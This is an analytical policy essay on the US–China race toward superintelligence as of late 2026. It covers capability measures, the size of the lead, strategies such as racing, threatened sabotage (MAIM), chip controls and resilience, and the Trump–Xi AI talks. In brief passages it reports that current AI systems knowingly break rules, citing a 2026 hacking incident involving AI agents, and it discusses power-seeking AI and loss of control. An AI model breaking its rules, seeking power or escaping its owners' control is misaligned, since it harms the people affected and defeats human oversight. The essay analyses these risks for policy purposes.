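Chinese leaders worry about a different loss of control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned publicly that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the country's political security. VandeHei concludes that the government most fears AI turning against the regime.

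Chinese state media say much about American motives but little about whether American companies will succeed. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say that anxiety about China is distorting American policy. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary of Chinese coverage by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Chinese experts' argument that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) draws on a Wired report about a group with links to American technology investors that had been stoking fear of China. The conclusion about containment is probably more persuasive in Beijing because the material came from the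 American debate, though that does not make it right.

Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said in September 2026 that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the government. His remark fits badly with Di's view that the Americans are chasing a mirage, because China would not need to prevent something impossible. Soviet officials were similarly divided over the Strategic Defense Initiative, which some of them thought both unworkable and dangerous.

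American statements of intent have also had effects inside China. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. By her account, reported in Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

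### What AI can do in December 2026

Much of what people doubted a few years ago has now happened. METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, that this "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, it would pass 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in a little over nine months.

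In late November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists these results along with a more modest one, in which a historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes.

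AI also does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic said in June that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement, according to Chow. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may already be visible, because AI engineering now depends so much on AI programs that write code.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that incremental advances in current methods were far from certain ever to match the breadth of human intelligence, and that research into provably reliable systems might "never bear fruit", however much money went into it. The first doubt looks much weaker now, but the second still stands because the systems have become far more capable without anyone proving them reliable.

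### What these results leave open

These results show that AI can do original research in at least some fields and finish long technical tasks without help, which is close to AGI by some definitions. They leave open whether superintelligence will follow, whether anyone could control it, and whether it would give its owner a decisive advantage.

The argument that superintelligence will follow soon depends on AI speeding up AI research. Before the recent results, experts forecast slower progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become more than ten times faster within five years. Skeptics of such acceleration point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before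 they change anything. Mathematics has no such delay, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about whether AI can be controlled. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the intentions of the system that wrote it hardly matter. There is no comparable check for whether a system will keep following its owner's wishes once it has the power to ignore them. Rendall and colleagues write that current systems knowingly break rules, citing the published investigations of a hacking incident in the summer of 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2023 survey measured only opinion, but 40 percent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that AI that seeks power would emerge by 2043.

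The debate over decisive advantage has changed least. Sheehan told Thompson he doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would let China disarm the United States, and said that specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. James Fearon has similar doubts about a disarming first strike. Others add that spies could quickly erase any lead. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of.

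Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real danger. This is a good reason not to rule out superintelligent weapons, but it is no reason to expect this particular one. Their better argument is that fear alone could cause a war. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to find its missile submarines might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if it was wrong.

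Gwern doubts that anyone has decided what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could use the year to hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, buy China off with a license, or simply enjoy faster economic growth. A lead is decisive only if the country holding it is willing to do something drastic with it before it runs out.

### The gap between the two countries

According to VandeHei, most of the experts Axios consults think the best American models are about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. He adds that there is no fully reliable way to measure the lead and that every new model changes the estimates.

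With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. If the best American models can handle 27-hour tasks and the Chinese ones follow the same curve six months later, the Chinese models can handle tasks of about 8.5 hours, a difference of 18.5 hours. After another year at the same pace, the figures would be about 272 and 86 hours, a difference of 186, while the lag would still be six months. An American who says the lead is growing could be right if he measures it in hours, and a Chinese observer who says it is steady could also be right if he measures it in months.

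Which country leads depends on the measure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares how widely people and companies in the two countries use AI, the measure Beijing is thought to care about most.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI, July 2024 | 65% | 83% |
| Respondents who use AI regularly for work, March 2025 (North America and Greater China) | 15% | 25% |
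| Working-age people who use AI, November 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| The same, in millions of people | 58 | 150 |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

The surveys asked different people different questions, and CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption. China does have a clear advantage in robots and electricity. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face. Some of those downloads are by American companies, so some of the AI use that surveys count as American runs on Chinese models.

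Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, and the legal writer Kevin Frazier argue that the United States is competing on the wrong measure and should move closer to China's approach by concentrating on practical applications. Their advice makes sense if superintelligence is far off or brings no decisive advantage, but it would be dangerous if Bessent is right.

### Why outsiders misjudge the gap

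Comparisons of American and Chinese AI usually cover only released models. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders know little about what Chinese companies have yet to release. If released Chinese models trail American ones by six months, and the Americans keep their best models private for four months while the Chinese do so for one, the real gap is nine months. If those private periods are reversed, the real gap is three months, but public tests would give the same results.

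The tests become less informative as models improve. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematical problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. In July 2025 the best score on its hardest level was about 5 percent. In September 2026 an OpenAI model scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the level saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. When the leader has nearly completed a test, the results can show that a follower is catching up but not how far the leader's abilities exceed the test, so gaps tend to look smaller on old tests than they are.

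Copying makes Chinese progress harder to interpret. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attacks. The score of a Chinese model trained this way partly measures American progress. A laboratory that relies on distillation can stay close behind but will struggle to take the lead, and it would fall back if the Americans stopped releasing their best models. Brookings thinks copying explains only part of the Chinese success, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations that leading American researchers recognize. Theft could narrow the gap much faster. Aschenbrenner assumed that American laboratories would remain easy to steal from when he forecast that China could compete.

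Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how much computing power they have. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched the leading American models of late 2025 on difficult reasoning tasks, and Brookings judges that the company "likely" had far less computing power. If that is right, Chinese engineers are very efficient and American chip controls hold them back less than Washington hopes. But the model's scores are also consistent with DeepSeek having more chips than outsiders think, in which case its engineers are less efficient than they seem and chips are getting past the controls.

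Both sides may also be looking for the wrong thing. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. Each country expects the kind of AGI that suits what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in the United States. Qian argues, in an essay that Thompson quotes, that this makes it hard for either to recognize what the other is building. In this new form of mirror-imaging, American analysts who count chips and test scores could miss a breakthrough in a Chinese robotics laboratory, and Chinese analysts who are waiting for capable robots could dismiss an American system that runs only in a data center.

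## 2025 and 2026: proposed strategies for answering a rival's superintelligence program

Nobody yet knows whether an American or Chinese superintelligence program would succeed, so a good strategy for answering one has to work tolerably well even if the program fails. Analysts have proposed five main strategies: racing, threatening sabotage, denying chips, building resilience, and watching. A CNAS commentary (2025) objected that the debate was splitting between a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and a policy of attacking anyone who tried to build it. It recommended starting from humility, because no one knew whether AGI was possible or what its effects would be. A year later, there is much less doubt that AGI is possible, but its effects are about as uncertain as before.

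### Racing and the Manhattan Trap

The argument for racing depends on two premises. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. The other is that states are reasonably rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. If both are true, the United States cannot afford to let China finish first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both premises for the sake of argument and conclude that they make a race self-defeating. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

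1. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it cancels that power's ability to retaliate. China would therefore have to regard an American program as a threat to its survival.
2. China would have good reason to attack the program before it succeeded, perhaps in a limited way that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war. It would hold back only if it failed to grasp the danger, did not know how far the program had got, or expected to win the race itself.
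3. The United States cannot count on any of these. The second premise rules out a failure to grasp the danger, and the huge data centers would be hard to hide. If China had a good chance of winning, the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.
4. Slow progress would let rivals catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast. Developers are also most likely to lose control when AI improves fast, because methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one.
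5. If the Americans won and kept control, a few people would hold more power than any court, legislature or army could check. The race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Better secrecy would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the American lead will not last, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

People who accept all this may still think a race is inevitable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the last two numbers, but their text makes the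 intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

That threshold is low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would race even if it trusted the other completely. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built. Suppose a country values sole possession of a controlled superintelligence at 20, and war or loss of control at 0. Racing alone is worth more to it than mutual restraint if it has a better than even chance of avoiding both disasters.

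Abraham and colleagues model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They find that two countries may both speed up even when each thinks the risks outweigh the benefit of being first, although cooperation is more stable in that case. But they assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, so their model cannot show how a government should respond to a program that may fail.

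Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would be rational. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not, and consider the two outcomes equally bad. They would then build it, unless an agreement cut the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence does not affect this comparison, because it lowers both risks by the same proportion. If success is only half as likely as the officials thought, they face a 5 percent risk from racing and a 10 percent risk from holding back. But the risk of war does not fall in the same way, because China might attack an American program even if that program was going to fail.

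The United States can hardly count on China understanding the danger too late to respond, now that American companies publish their spending and ambitions and a leading Communist Party journal has warned of an "intelligence explosion". Advocates of racing could fairly argue that China might still be too late. The Manhattan Project benefited from such a delay, since German leaders did not take an American bomb seriously.

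Another reply is that the government could make a race safer by running AGI development itself as a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes four priorities and seven safety features for such a project. These might help prevent loss of control, but a single state project would look more like a weapons program to Beijing. It would also concentrate power further and be easier to destroy in one attack.

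*The Manhattan Trap* makes a convincing argument against people who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. The argument does not apply to those who expect large but ordinary economic and military benefits, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that is about to produce superintelligence. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM would disrupt a project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Its advocates think that states will act this way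 anyway and that it is the safest course available.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the descriptive claim into three premises. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and that China makes the threats. Each estimate in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

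| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Many influential Chinese doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence; nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up quickly |
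| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing or fear looking weak |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how MAIM can fail even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

For the threat to work, each government must be able to track the other's progress and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think both conditions hold today. Data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and intelligence agencies are eager to spy on a rival's technology. MAIM's advocates want to preserve these conditions, so they advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Delaney points out that someone who favored MAIM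 might even stop short of the best available cybersecurity. A government that can see into a rival's laboratory may also be able to steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Delaney objects that this line is blurred, and that a state could cross it in small steps, none of which would seem worth a crisis. Progress in 2026 supports him, since AI already does a growing share of AI research and nobody can identify the day this began. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that once a recursion began, rivals might have only days or weeks to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

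They also argue that a vague threat can still work. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response. And a government could start with minor sabotage to warn its rival that the rival had gone too far. These points are reasonable for threats in general, but everyone would know if the power grid went down, while an AI project might look much the same from outside before and after it went too far.

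A harder problem is that the threatened penalty may be too small to deter a rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. A threatened state therefore has little to lose by continuing its program and hoping to avoid sabotage.

A numerical example shows how this works when the program may fail anyway. Suppose the owner spends 10 units on a program that would be worth 100 if it worked. The rival would lose 100 if the program worked. Sabotage would stop 80 percent of programs that would otherwise work, but the risk of war it creates is equivalent to a loss of 20 for the rival. If both sides agree on the program's chance of success, the results are as follows.

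| Chance that the program works if left alone | Would the rival sabotage it? | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No | Gives up, because the program is not worth its cost |
| 10–25% | No | Carries on |
| 25–50% | Yes | Gives up because of the threat |
| Above 50% | Yes | Carries on, and the rival attacks |

A rival's threat to sabotage a superintelligence program deters its owner only when the program's chance of success is between 25 and 50 percent. Below that range, the program is too unlikely to succeed for the rival to risk war over it. Above it, the owner has so much to gain that it would proceed even if the program had only a small chance of surviving sabotage. If sabotage stopped only 60 percent of working programs, the threat would never deter anyone.

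The two sides may also misjudge each other's estimates. An American company might put its chance of success at 40 percent but believe that Beijing puts it at 20. The company would carry on, expecting no attack. If Beijing also put the chance at 40 percent, its attack would surprise the company.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if those drew fewer threats. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. But by then its rival would have to choose between a serious attack and accepting defeat, which is the choice MAIM is supposed to prevent.

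In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. The main finding of a later version, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that preventive war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM depends on leaders holding much the same beliefs, because a government that did not fear a rival's superintelligence would not threaten to sabotage it. Persuading Beijing of the danger in order to make the threat more credible would therefore also make an attack more likely.

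Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack whether or not anyone had named the policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper that models American and Chinese choices, also finds that the two countries sabotage each other in the simplest version of the game, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. MAIM's proposals for agreed limits and inspections could make that outcome less dangerous. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience, without the threat of preventive war.

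### Denying chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and CNAS recommends keeping American resources and technology from helping China's AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But Washington was still debating in September whether and how to restrict China's access to chips (CNAS, 2026).

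Chip controls can delay a rival in two ways. Suppose China's computing power for AI would double every year without them. Controls that cut the total to a quarter would put China two years behind where it would have been, but the delay would not grow. Controls that lengthened the doubling time to eighteen months would put China one year behind after three years and two years behind after six. Better software would shorten either delay, by a year if Chinese engineers learned to get the same results from half as many chips.

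The strategy assumes that superintelligence will need enormous numbers of advanced chips. That looks right for current methods, but Delaney suggests that a chip shortage could push Chinese developers toward new designs that need less computing power. Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor similarly pushed Iraq toward another way of making a nuclear bomb, which Western analysts then overlooked. An American agency that judged Chinese progress by counting chips might likewise overlook the new designs.

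Export controls also show Beijing that Washington considers these chips vital, which strengthens the case for China to make its own. China has already chosen to limit imports of a powerful American chip to protect its own manufacturers, so the controls may reduce the United States' future influence over China's supply.

Very effective controls could make an attack more likely. According to Katzke and Futerman, China has few reasons to tolerate an American program, and one of them is that it expects to win. Delaney likewise thinks China may not bother with sabotage if it can stay close behind the Americans. If China had no hope of keeping up, it would have less reason to be patient. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it could neither disrupt nor copy its rivals' systems.

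Critics also say that controls damage cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the effort to slow Chinese companies has affected global supply chains and impeded an international framework for developing AI safely. Supporters can answer that China has more reason to bargain when it is behind. Judging between these views is hard without knowing how much faster Chinese companies would have moved if there had been no controls.

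Denial is still less dangerous than threatening sabotage, and easier to reverse. Its value depends mostly on how the leader uses the time it gains. If American companies use a one-year lead to train a stronger system sooner, denial will have done nothing to keep that system under control.

### Resilience and countermeasures

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND (2026) start from the fear that drives the race, which is that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, by protecting its own AI industry and finding ways to counter new weapons. The strategy aims to keep as many options open as possible whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

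The idea comes from measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. For example, dispersing American bombers and putting missiles on submarines were worthwhile even though the missile gap did not exist. In the 1980s, Soviet planners found similar value in cheap countermeasures to the Strategic Defense Initiative.

Rideout requires weaker assumptions about feasibility than racing does. If superintelligence never arrives, better protection for power grids and data centers will still help against ordinary hackers, accidents and less capable AI. RAND argued in July 2026 that the ability to cope with damaging AI incidents could give a country a strategic advantage if such incidents become more common.

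Countermeasures against a superintelligence are hard to design because nobody knows what weapons it would invent. Soviet engineers could design a missile to survive a laser because they knew roughly how lasers worked. But to prevent a decisive advantage, a government only needs to preserve its ability to retaliate, which is a much narrower task than countering every possible weapon. James Fearon thinks a government could do this even against superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge whether it could. This uncertainty is the main weakness of Rideout.

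Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, because it would protect projects that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily protected race would cause panic, since rivals could no longer stop a project with limited sabotage. But protection could also discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a government protects. Missile submarines, power grids and communications help it survive a rival's success, while an underground data center mainly helps it build superintelligence undisturbed. A government that wanted to reassure its rival could protect submarines, grids and communications before data centers.

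Resilience would be much less useful if the rival lost control of its system. A country might survive an AI that damaged some networks before its owners shut it down, but ordinary precautions would probably not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. Rideout does not slow development, so it does little to prevent such a loss of control.

### Watching and preparing

The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States and China should do if AGI arrives, without predicting whether it will. It divides the future into four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. It also lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, including economic growth, new weapons and a loss of control. It recommends that Washington talk to Beijing about AGI, track technical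 progress, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first.

CNAS also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. At an online event, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers.

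Stokes's report calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com (2026). Headlines emphasized the strikes, though Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, explained that Stokes wanted drills. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported the accusation that he was extremely reckless for using an unproven technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Even preparation can provoke a rival if officials discuss it in public.

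Stokes's question is still a good one, and asking it early could restrain a government as well as prepare it. A written standard, agreed before a crisis, would make it harder for analysts to reverse the burden of proof, as American analysts did before the invasion of Iraq.

Suppose analysts see a 50 percent chance that a Chinese program will produce superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, and a 40 percent chance that a strike would stop the program for good. The strike would then have a 6 percent chance of preventing Chinese dominance. To be worthwhile on those grounds, it would have to avert a harm about 17 times as great as the harm it was expected to cause. Intelligence gathering might improve the first estimate, and perhaps the third, but it could not settle the second, because Chinese officials also do not know whether superintelligence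 would give them that advantage.

RAND has tested how officials might handle such uncertainty in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants respond to a crisis as advisers to the president, with someone playing the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

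The participants had to decide whether to believe both technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Their advice depended heavily on what they already thought about the technology. Those who expected a large advantage for whoever came first wanted aggressive action, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up the American effort or counter the Chinese one. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

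The exercise shows that informed people can interpret the same report differently, but it does not show what China would do. The $200 billion Chinese program in the exercise was supposed to alarm the participants, but that sum is less than a third of the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026.

Other exercises have dealt with the dangers of AI itself. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that participants wanted rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. CIGI's *AI National Security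 Scenarios* drew on a one-day exercise that the Canadian government helped run in spring 2025, and concluded that governments should immediately start preparing for the most difficult cases.

Watching and preparing takes few resources, but it can become an excuse for delay. The evidence may never be conclusive, and even a government that has practiced its response must decide when to use it. The strategy works best if officials decide in advance which developments would make them change course, and start early on any preparations that would take too long to finish if begun later.

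### How the strategies compare

The table compares the strategies by how well each would serve the country that adopts it. The third outcome is based on the assumption that the owner controls the superintelligence.

| Strategy | Superintelligence does not arrive | It arrives without decisive advantage | It arrives with decisive advantage | It arrives and nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
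| Racing | Expensive over-response, with some useful technology | Economic gains, but a risk of war for a temporary lead | Very good for the winner, disastrous for the loser | Makes the disaster likelier and leaves less time to prevent it |
| Threatening sabotage | Risks war over nothing | Risks war over a tolerable loss | Could prevent a rival's dominance, if the threat works | Could buy time, if someone acts early enough |
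| Denying chips | Lost sales and worse relations | Slows the rival's gains somewhat | Buys time, but may tempt the rival to attack | Helps only if the leader slows down too |
| Resilience and countermeasures | Some waste, but protection against ordinary threats | Good, because it limits the harm from new weapons | Helps only if it preserves the ability to retaliate | Limits smaller accidents, but probably not this one |
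| Watching and preparing | Small cost | Good, because policy can adjust | Helps only if the warning comes in time | Helps only if the warning leads someone to stop |

Resilience and watching work well in the first two columns, have some value in the others, and complement each other. Denial works acceptably in most columns if the controls are moderate, but it is never the best choice by itself.

Racing is clearly the best strategy only in the third column, and only for the side that wins. Threatening sabotage makes sense only in the last two columns, and a government that adopts this strategy risks war before it knows which column describes its situation.

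None of the five strategies works well if nobody can control superintelligence. A country could carry out any of them competently and still be harmed by a system that someone else built.

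## 2026: US–China talks and the design of agreements on an uncertain capability

A government that wants to be safe from a superintelligence nobody can control has to persuade its rival to stop building one too. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. They agreed to keep talking, but neither government promised in writing to limit what it builds.

### What the two governments put in writing

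Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

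The White House published nearly the same commitments as China, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the American text calls the subject "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. President Trump adopted the phrase because he dislikes the word "AI", and he uses it for the whole technology, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI far more capable than people. If the two governments ever promise to restrict "super intelligence", they will first have to agree on which systems the term covers, including whether it covers chatbots.

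Officials had held one round of talks just before the summit. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports that it took place under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism, which also deals with tariffs. That probably makes it easier to link AI safety to trade, for better or worse. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Biden administration officials had also met Chinese counterparts to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result.

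The incident channel is the most useful of these commitments because its value does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital network, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. Neither government's sentence about the channel defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

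### What rests on one side's word

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that he also rejected global regulation of AI.

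The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's own statement, not a joint one. About 45 minutes later, Xinhua released a second English version that used "security risks" instead. Chinese has one word for both safety and security, so negotiators could agree on the Chinese text while the Americans thought of systems that escape control and the Chinese thought of foreign hackers.

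The claim about military decisions comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who made it on television the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions, one requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and the other covering only "major" military actions. The second might allow thousands of drones that pick their own targets, which the first would forbid. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. By comparison, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in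 its written summary of the meeting.

Even a written rule of this kind would limit how militaries use AI, not how capable anyone may make it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

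Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. So far it is only a British proposal, made eleven days after Trump rejected global regulation. Disclosure of incidents may be its most promising part, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted a version of it between themselves.

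### How doubt can help negotiators

Countries can find a ban easier to accept when neither knows who would benefit from continuing. Suppose winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100 to either country, losing it is worth −100, and the race itself reduces each country's payoff by 10. If both see their chances as even, each expects to lose 10 by racing, and both should prefer a ban.

Now suppose everyone knows that the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning. It expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 50 from the race, while China expects to lose 70. A bargain is still possible, but China would have to offer concessions worth between 50 and 70, perhaps on trade or territory. Concessions that large are hard to arrange and even harder to guarantee. Better information about who is ahead can therefore make an agreement more difficult to reach.

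A ban on superintelligence would also be easier to agree on because nobody has built it, so no army relies on it and no general's command depends on it. The ABM Treaty and the ban on environmental warfare were easier to sign because neither side was counting on the weapons they restricted. This advantage is shrinking, since companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers. But they could use those data centers for ordinary AI, so a ban on much stronger systems would threaten the profits they hope for more than their existing business.

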